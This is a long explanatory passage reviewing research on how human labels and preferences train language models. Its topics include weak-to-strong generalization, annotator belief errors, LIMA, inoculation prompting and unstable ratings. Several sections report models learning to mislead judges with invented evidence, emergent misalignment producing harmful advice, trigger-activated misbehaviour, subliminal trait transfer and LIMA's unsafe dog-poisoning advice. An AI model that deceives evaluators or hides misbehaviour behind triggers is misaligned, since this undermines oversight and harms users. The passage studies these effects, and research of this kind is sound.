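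Cohen and Hutter's claim is about extinction, not accuracy or intent. A model that marks the warm-battery email "not urgent" because the annotators would have is a good imitation and safe in their sense, but the customer still has a dangerous battery. The claim also covers only models trained to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with systems that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible, which they consider dangerous enough to restrict. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, but the last stage of RLHF rewards high scores, so their argument does not automatically apply to that stage. Their argument also doesn't make the SmartVault safe, because even if the reporter only imitates people, a separate search is looking for actions that people would approve of.

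### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested whether a model copies a less capable teacher. People cannot yet serve as the weak teachers of models that surpass them at everything, so the researchers used a small model instead. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

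gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the student 78, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 86. The student has recovered (78 − 70)/(86 − 70), or half, of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that perfectly copied its teacher's answers would also get 70 right, so it would recover none of the gap.

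We can also count copied errors in the same example. Suppose the student gives the teacher's answer on 82 questions, and let y be the number of errors it copied. The student is right on the 82 − y questions where it agrees with a correct teacher and the 30 − y where it disagrees with a wrong one. Its total is 78, so (82 − y) + (30 − y) = 78, which gives y = 17. The student has copied 17 of the teacher's 30 errors, corrected the other 13, and made 5 new ones.

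Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the preference comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only slightly stronger than their teachers, but almost none of it when their teachers were the weakest models. They usually recovered about 10% on the preference comparisons, and almost never more than 20%. The preference result matters most for chatbots because RLHF depends on these labels.

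The students did copy errors. In many cases, they agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is only possible if some of the shared answers were wrong. When the gap in ability was large, a student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began learning the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

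The student did much better on the language tasks when the researchers added a loss term that rewards it for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's errors. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct labels more often than the labels it had trained on. That is good evidence for the optimists, since the student learned the task better than its teacher's labels expressed it. But no single method worked in every setting. More training on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the preferences, raised the share recovered on the comparisons by only about 10 to 20 points.

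Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This may not apply to human errors. The students had never trained on the output of small models before the experiment, so those models' mistakes may have been hard to learn. Human errors may be easier to copy, because the students had already trained on a great deal of human writing and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, and also because people have discussed many of the test tasks online, so pretraining may already have taught the students the answers.

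*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of this picture with mathematics and experiments on language models. The paper derives limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and it warns against training too long on a weak teacher's labels. A student can improve on its teacher only by disagreeing with it, and for tasks with numerical outputs the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree.

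### When people approve wrong answers

Human judges can mistake a wrong answer for a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened before and after training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the people who judged the outputs did not.

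For the reading task, they trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. Human evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests, and this reward matched their verdicts better than the full set of tests did.

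Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table gives percentages, and its first two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved: before | Wrong outputs approved: after | Mistaken verdicts on all outputs: before | Mistaken verdicts on all outputs: after |
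|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard. When checking programs, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before.

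The trained models had become more convincing. They invented quotations and statistics to support a wrong option, and they contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

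A year later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which was too little to determine the right answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

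They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer model that could handle the full passage and letting it reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in the original setup, it did not fall as the reward rose.

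In a reply posted with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text.

The critique greatly weakens the reading results as evidence about well-built RLHF, but it does less damage to the programming results. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human study. The original reading experiment still illustrates training in which neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, so the reward can measure only how persuasive an argument is. When both had the whole passage, training for approval also made the model more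 accurate.

### When a false belief looks like a preference

Annotators who know what they want can still give misleading labels if they are wrong about the facts. Suppose a robot can take a short route of six steps, one of them beside a hole, or a long route of ten steps that avoids it. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. If the ground is firm, it loses 6 points on the short route and 10 on the long one. An annotator who wrongly believes the robot has a one-in-three chance of falling into the hole expects it to lose about 39 points on the short route (6 + 100/3), and so chooses the long one.

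The annotator wants what the designers want, a quick and safe trip. But a reward model built on the assumption that the annotator is right about the ground can't attribute the choice of a longer route to a mistake. It may instead learn to reward long routes, or to penalize being near holes even when there is no danger, and a robot trained on it will keep taking detours.

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. They had 211 people help plan routes for a cartoon elf, who had to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers told a random subset that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery. Everyone had the same goal. Participants never saw the elf walk a planned route, so they could not learn which description was true.

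People who thought the ground was slippery gave feedback that favoured routes away from the holes. Through their effect on people's beliefs, the instructions shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on maps that showed grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and by 0.33 on maps that showed ice (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers found no reliable difference between three kinds of feedback (choosing one of two routes, redrawing a route and blocking the elf's path), so asking for a different kind would probably not solve the problem.

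The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs did not explain, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers expected. The instructions were blunter than most real misunderstandings, too. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence that a change in what people believe can look like a change in what they want.

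*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect their preferences. For example, an annotator might prefer a fast route along a cliff for a skilled driver and a slower one for a beginner. In simulations, it was often a mistake for annotators to assume that the agent would act perfectly. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the trained agent can be, which depends on how far annotators' beliefs are from an ideal set.

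One remedy is to model the annotator's beliefs explicitly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that hovers between a ball and the camera, so that it seems to be holding the ball, and the annotator approves. A standard reward model would give credit to the hovering, whereas the paper proposes giving credit to the successful grasp that the annotator believed had happened.

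The paper describes a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. Suppose an annotator's score is the sum of the values they place on grasping a ball and knocking over a cup. They give 5 points to a video in which they believe the robot hand only grasped the ball, and 2 points when they believe it did both. Grasping the ball must therefore be worth 5, and knocking over the cup −3. The project can then score a robot that knocks over the cup while only seeming to grasp the ball, as long as the project can find out what really happened. If the annotator had believed that both things happened in every video, only the sum of the two values would be known. The paper proves that this ambiguity disappears when the annotators' beliefs cover enough combinations of features to work out the value of every possible combination.

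That is a theoretical result, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely or even list all the features they use. Correcting annotators' beliefs before they label is more practical. Dandekar and colleagues found that simple interventions could change what annotators believed about an agent's abilities. The company with the inbox could likewise tell its annotators that a warm battery is dangerous, if someone there knows it is.

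## What language models infer from example answers

The strongest case that labels work builds on the optimists' argument that they only need to draw out what a pretrained model already represents. If the pretraining data included good explanations, polite refusals and careful advice, a few example answers may be enough to show the model which behaviour annotators want.

### A thousand example answers

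In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 prompts with answers, without preference comparisons. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

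People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also tended to do better than a copy of LLaMa fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Follow-up experiments support the idea that the examples mostly drew out existing abilities. The 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations, yet LIMA could hold one, though not very well. After the researchers added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. A smaller model did not improve with up to 16 times as much data, but it did improve with more varied prompts and better answers. As training went on, LIMA's own answers improved even though it became worse at predicting held-out human answers, so its usefulness evidently did not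 come from matching the annotators' exact words.

However, only 13 of the thousand examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

The hypothesis has held up only in part. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of school mathematics or multi-step questions. The specialised copies did far better at their own tasks, so fine-tuning can improve more than style. Developers have also moved away from tiny datasets; Tülu 3, for example, uses about a million examples. But a small set of good answers can still turn a capable pretrained model into a passable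 assistant, and strong students' success in correcting weak teachers also supports the hypothesis.

If a few examples can select a whole manner of answering, they can also select one that nobody intended.

### Broad lessons from narrow examples

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity.

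How often it happens depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, so that gibberish would not inflate the rate.

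The most informative part of the study is a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, although the model was trained on the same code.

A calculation shows how the request could make such a difference. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that its answers come from an honest assistant and a 1% probability that they come from a malicious one. Suppose also that when a user asks for ordinary code, the honest assistant leaves in a serious flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. One flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, from 1:99 to about 1:2, and a second raises the probability of malice to 96%. If the user wants flawed code for a class, both assistants supply it equally often, so the odds stay at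 1:99. Training does not carry out this exact calculation, but the control suggests that it does something similar, with the model learning both from the answer and from what the answer implies about whoever would give it.

Nadaf found some direct support for this in Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Removing that difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. The model therefore seems to have represented a reckless speaker before anyone trained it to act like one. But removing the difference also stopped the model from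 learning the narrow task, so this is not yet a practical remedy.

Other explanations put less weight on the implied speaker. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work arguing that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than behaving badly on only one task. These accounts could all be partly right. Domingues and colleagues note that they are hard to compare because researchers have tested each on different models and data.

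Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 10% to 28%, for example, Δ is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also dropped almost seven points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

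The original insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions in these models, although the larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The security-class control also failed in Nadaf's own training runs, where between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on ordinary insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the class version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when ordinary insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the class version did. These rates are low and come from one model, so they don't refute the result for GPT-4o, but the control is less well established than the broad effect.

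### Changing the lesson by changing the request

If the request determines what a model learns from an answer, developers can change what it learns by rewriting only the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with a toy dataset of mathematics answers, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits when trained on it. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

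Cross-entropy helps explain the result. As in the inbox example, each label pushes its score up by 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives it, so a label that is already likely changes the model little. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, a Spanish example gives a push of 0.99. If the added instruction raises that probability to 98%, the push falls to 0.02. Capitals are still unlikely, so the model keeps learning to use them.

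Tan and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment. They placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and statements of unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without that sentence, all three datasets had caused some broad misalignment, even the harmless one about taste. With it, the misalignment almost vanished, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar sentence that only mentioned writing code did not help. Tan and colleagues think the security-class request also worked by making the flawed code unsurprising.

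A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, so developers can compare candidate instructions without training a model on each one. This dependence is also a weakness, because some instructions don't bring out the behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions often failed to bring out bad advice at all, perhaps because the untrained model refused to give it.

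The unwanted lesson may also remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could make it broadly misaligned again, and they could not explain why. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with inoculation and two other remedies, mixing in harmless examples and training on good answers afterwards. The treated models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when something in the conversation acted as a trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced this triggered misbehavior by leaving the instruction off a small set of clean examples, but its models would still misbehave on request.

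These experiments show a gap in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Annotators read instructions that explain what the answers are for, but the model usually trains only on prompts and answers. It has to infer the purpose from those, and it can learn very different things from the same answer depending on which purpose it infers.

### Traits in unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through answers that have no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model and never received the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning it often named the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

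The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student model is trained. Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, of rank 1, adjusts 8,000. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

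Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was an artifact of the LoRA adapters. In their experiments it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was instead strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference, though it needed far more data, so the effect is not confined to LoRA.

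Subliminal learning is also fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using the model's default opening instruction. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced subliminal learning in eight new tasks, but not for every animal. When the student was trained on summaries, it picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

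Cloud and colleagues' theoretical account depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ to those weights, and let the matrix J record how much each output moves when each weight moves. On any given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. With a squared-error loss, one training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

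δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, δ describes a change to some other network and the argument fails.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The table shows how many students ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparable student trained on neutral numbers did, and the median rise in preference among those that did.

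| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer still occurs when the teacher and student start from different models, but it is usually tiny. Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became much better at counting letters after training on text from a teacher with that skill. In one setup, its score rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than before training.

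Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes it to a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes the model towards the trait. For some animals, including raccoons and frogs, no such push worked, and preferences for them did not transfer either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its preference into the numbers so that only a near-copy can unscramble it. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier work. But when Tang and colleagues drew fresh numbers at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each one, these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data mostly amplify tendencies the student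 already had.

### Whether annotators pass on their own traits

The argument about a common starting point does not apply to human annotators, because they share no weights with the models they train. It applies when developers have one model write the example answers for a closely related model, which matters now that models write most such answers. People can still leave traits in the data through the answers they choose.

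*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shows how much a set of ordinary choices between answers can convey to a model. The method scores existing preference comparisons by how much a particular instruction raises the probability a model assigns to the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For example, if a model normally assigns the chosen answer twice the probability of the rejected one, but six times the probability when told to flatter the user, the comparison scores log 6 − log 2, or 1.10. The researchers then train a new model on the highest-scoring comparisons, without the instruction.

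Together, the comparisons favour flattery, though none of them has to mention it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that comparisons selected in this way from a public dataset made several models more sycophantic (readier to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false) or more misaligned. Randomly selected comparisons had less effect. Unlike number sequences, the selected comparisons affected models unrelated to the one that selected them.

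This shows that ordinary-looking preference data can carry a hidden trait, but not that annotators introduced one. A program picked the comparisons because they favoured the trait, and the choices of any real group of annotators would favour it much less consistently.

The largest relevant study with people is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated model answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3 points less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings gave answers about 5 points more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives'. The difference between models trained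 on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants' ratings was of similar size.

These effects were limited to the quality people had rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and the models trained on emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. This is mild evidence against hidden transfer, but the study was not designed to test for it. The prompts all dealt with gender, so the data were not neutral, and the researchers checked only one other quality, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

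A direct test would train models on comparisons that people from different groups made between answers to everyday questions, then check whether the models' answers on unrelated subjects reflect those groups' opinions. Such tests have so far been small and have found no reliable effect. They could easily have missed a weak one, so the claim that annotators pass on their own traits through neutral data remains unproven.

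### Answers the model could not have known

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate answers. Suppose a user asks when a small company opened, and an annotator looks up the year and writes "1987". The annotator means to teach the model to give correct answers. But if pretraining never taught the model this fact, the prompt gives it no basis for predicting 1987 over 1985 or 1991. The model can lower its loss on such questions in general only by learning to answer them with a confident year. If no annotator writes "I don't know", the model minimizes its loss by giving that answer zero probability.

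Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked Google's PaLM 2 many factual questions several times each to find out which answers it already knew. Then they fine-tuned copies of it on equally large sets of correct answers. After long training, a copy trained only on facts the model had not known answered 25.8% of new test questions correctly, while a copy trained on facts it had sometimes got right answered 43.2% correctly.

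The model took longer to learn the unknown facts, and most of the damage came after it had learned them. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, the two copies scored 37.5% and 43.6%. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped in a preliminary experiment. The study covers one model and short factual questions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

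Kang, Wallace and colleagues offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). A model tends to answer an unfamiliar question the way its training examples answered other unfamiliar questions. If those answers stated specific facts, the model makes up a specific fact, and if they were some form of "I don't know", it gives that answer too.

Annotators can't easily apply this, because they know what they had to look up but not what the model has already learned. The right example also differs between models. An answer that trains a large model to state a fact it has learned may train a smaller one, fine-tuned on the same data, to invent facts.

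## What a preference comparison measures

When annotators compare two responses, they don't have to supply facts that the model never learned, because the model wrote both. But their choices can be hard to interpret, because the training data record which response they chose and not why. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel. One draft reply apologises at length and explains the delay, and the other gives the new delivery date in a single line. If an annotator picks the short one, the reward model learns to score it higher, whether the annotator firmly believes that customers want short replies, had no opinion and picked one arbitrarily, or liked the short reply only because the last ten drafts were tediously long.

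### From no opinion to a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, drawing on sixty years of research into how people respond to surveys.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave only weakly related answers to several of them. Many apparently had no opinion. Krosnick later argued that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as a survey option dramatically changes the distribution of answers, but an annotator who has to pick one of two responses doesn't have that option.

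A *constructed preference* is one that people form on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option and then rate the rejected one higher. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. Such answers still carry some information. An annotator who would pick the short reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a reward model can reasonably learn that preference.

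A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself. An annotator may misread a response, or three annotators may interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative, one as comforting and one as practical. Asking them again would not reveal the different interpretations, because each annotator would give the same answer.

A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. It also predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes.

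Labels from annotators who have no opinion do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 75% of annotators with an opinion prefer the short reply, but a fifth of all annotators have no opinion and choose at random. The short reply then wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of comparisons. The reward gap that best fits the labels shrinks from ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, but the short reply still gets the higher reward. The damage is worse if annotators without an opinion tend to favour, for example, whichever response appears first. Collecting more labels would then give a more precise estimate of a preference that nobody has.

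### How stable the ratings are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and rate the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. Choosing between two concrete responses may be easier than giving a rating, so comparisons could be more stable than these results suggest.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

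These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They counted a big swing on a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference it might express, but the annotator might have been reacting to the rest of the conversation. The 44 cases are also weak evidence of how common instability is, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In their wider estimates for PRISM, the share of similar pairs with ratings at least 15 points apart is 19.9% in the main results but 54.9% in an appendix, for the same similarity threshold.

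PluriHarms has a cleaner test, using three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. The same annotator's two harm ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100, the maximum, to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases an annotator rated that prompt more than 15 points below the other one. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority of answers depended on the wording.

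Instability matters more if it pushes the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms annotator by how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, compared with random sets of their own ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They also state in the abstract that filtering moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves, and removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

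It is also doubtful that this score measures inconsistency. An annotator who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty a 40 and a graphic one a 95 looks inconsistent next to one who gives every such prompt a 90, but may be making a distinction that the other ignores. Filtering by this score could therefore remove some of the more careful annotators. In simulated votes by panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

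They still want to use preference data, but they trust it only when there is a shared understanding of the question, stable views and a neutral interface. These conditions often aren't met when annotators judge political neutrality or emotional support. A basic check is to have annotators repeat some of their ratings. If a project pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% of them adds $250. This would catch annotators who answer at random, but not those who consistently misunderstand the question.

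### Asking the same people in a different way

If annotators had firm preferences, the format of the question would make little difference to their answers. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses. Each annotator compared the two responses in a pair and, at a different time, rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

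An annotator's ratings of two responses and their direct comparison of the same pair gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time. Two different annotators comparing the same pair agreed about as often (59%). In most of the mismatches, the annotator preferred a response in one format and had no preference in the other. Annotators favoured one response in the comparison and the other in the ratings in only 12% of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. Some of the mismatch could also arise because people don't always answer the same question the same way, which the study could have estimated by asking it twice in the same format.

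A forced choice also doesn't record whether the losing response was any good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when the wider federation formed, are reasonable answers, but a method that picks one winner discards the other.

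Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, and the actual share was 79%. Chua and colleagues see the 79% as a sign of coexisting points of view, but it shows only that people are often happy with several responses, not why. The participants' written reasons, some of which were based on local customs or practical concerns, are better evidence of different points of view.

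### What the reward model makes of many people's choices

Even if every annotator has a clear and stable preference, something can go wrong when a project pools their choices. Suppose 60% of customers gain 1 point of benefit if they get reply A instead of reply B, while the other 40% lose 10 points. The average effect of choosing A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so B is better by 3.4 points on average. But if all annotators choose what is best for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting rewards then favour A:

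r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

With a small β, reinforcement learning can then turn even this slight lead into a near-certainty, as it did with the 7-to-3 preference earlier.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices makes it mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly. They call the users' income *hidden context*, meaning information that affects people's choices but isn't included in the reward model's input. An annotator's identity or instructions can be hidden context too.

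More comparisons would not help. If the 40% lost only 1 point instead of 10, A would be better on average by 0.2 points, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

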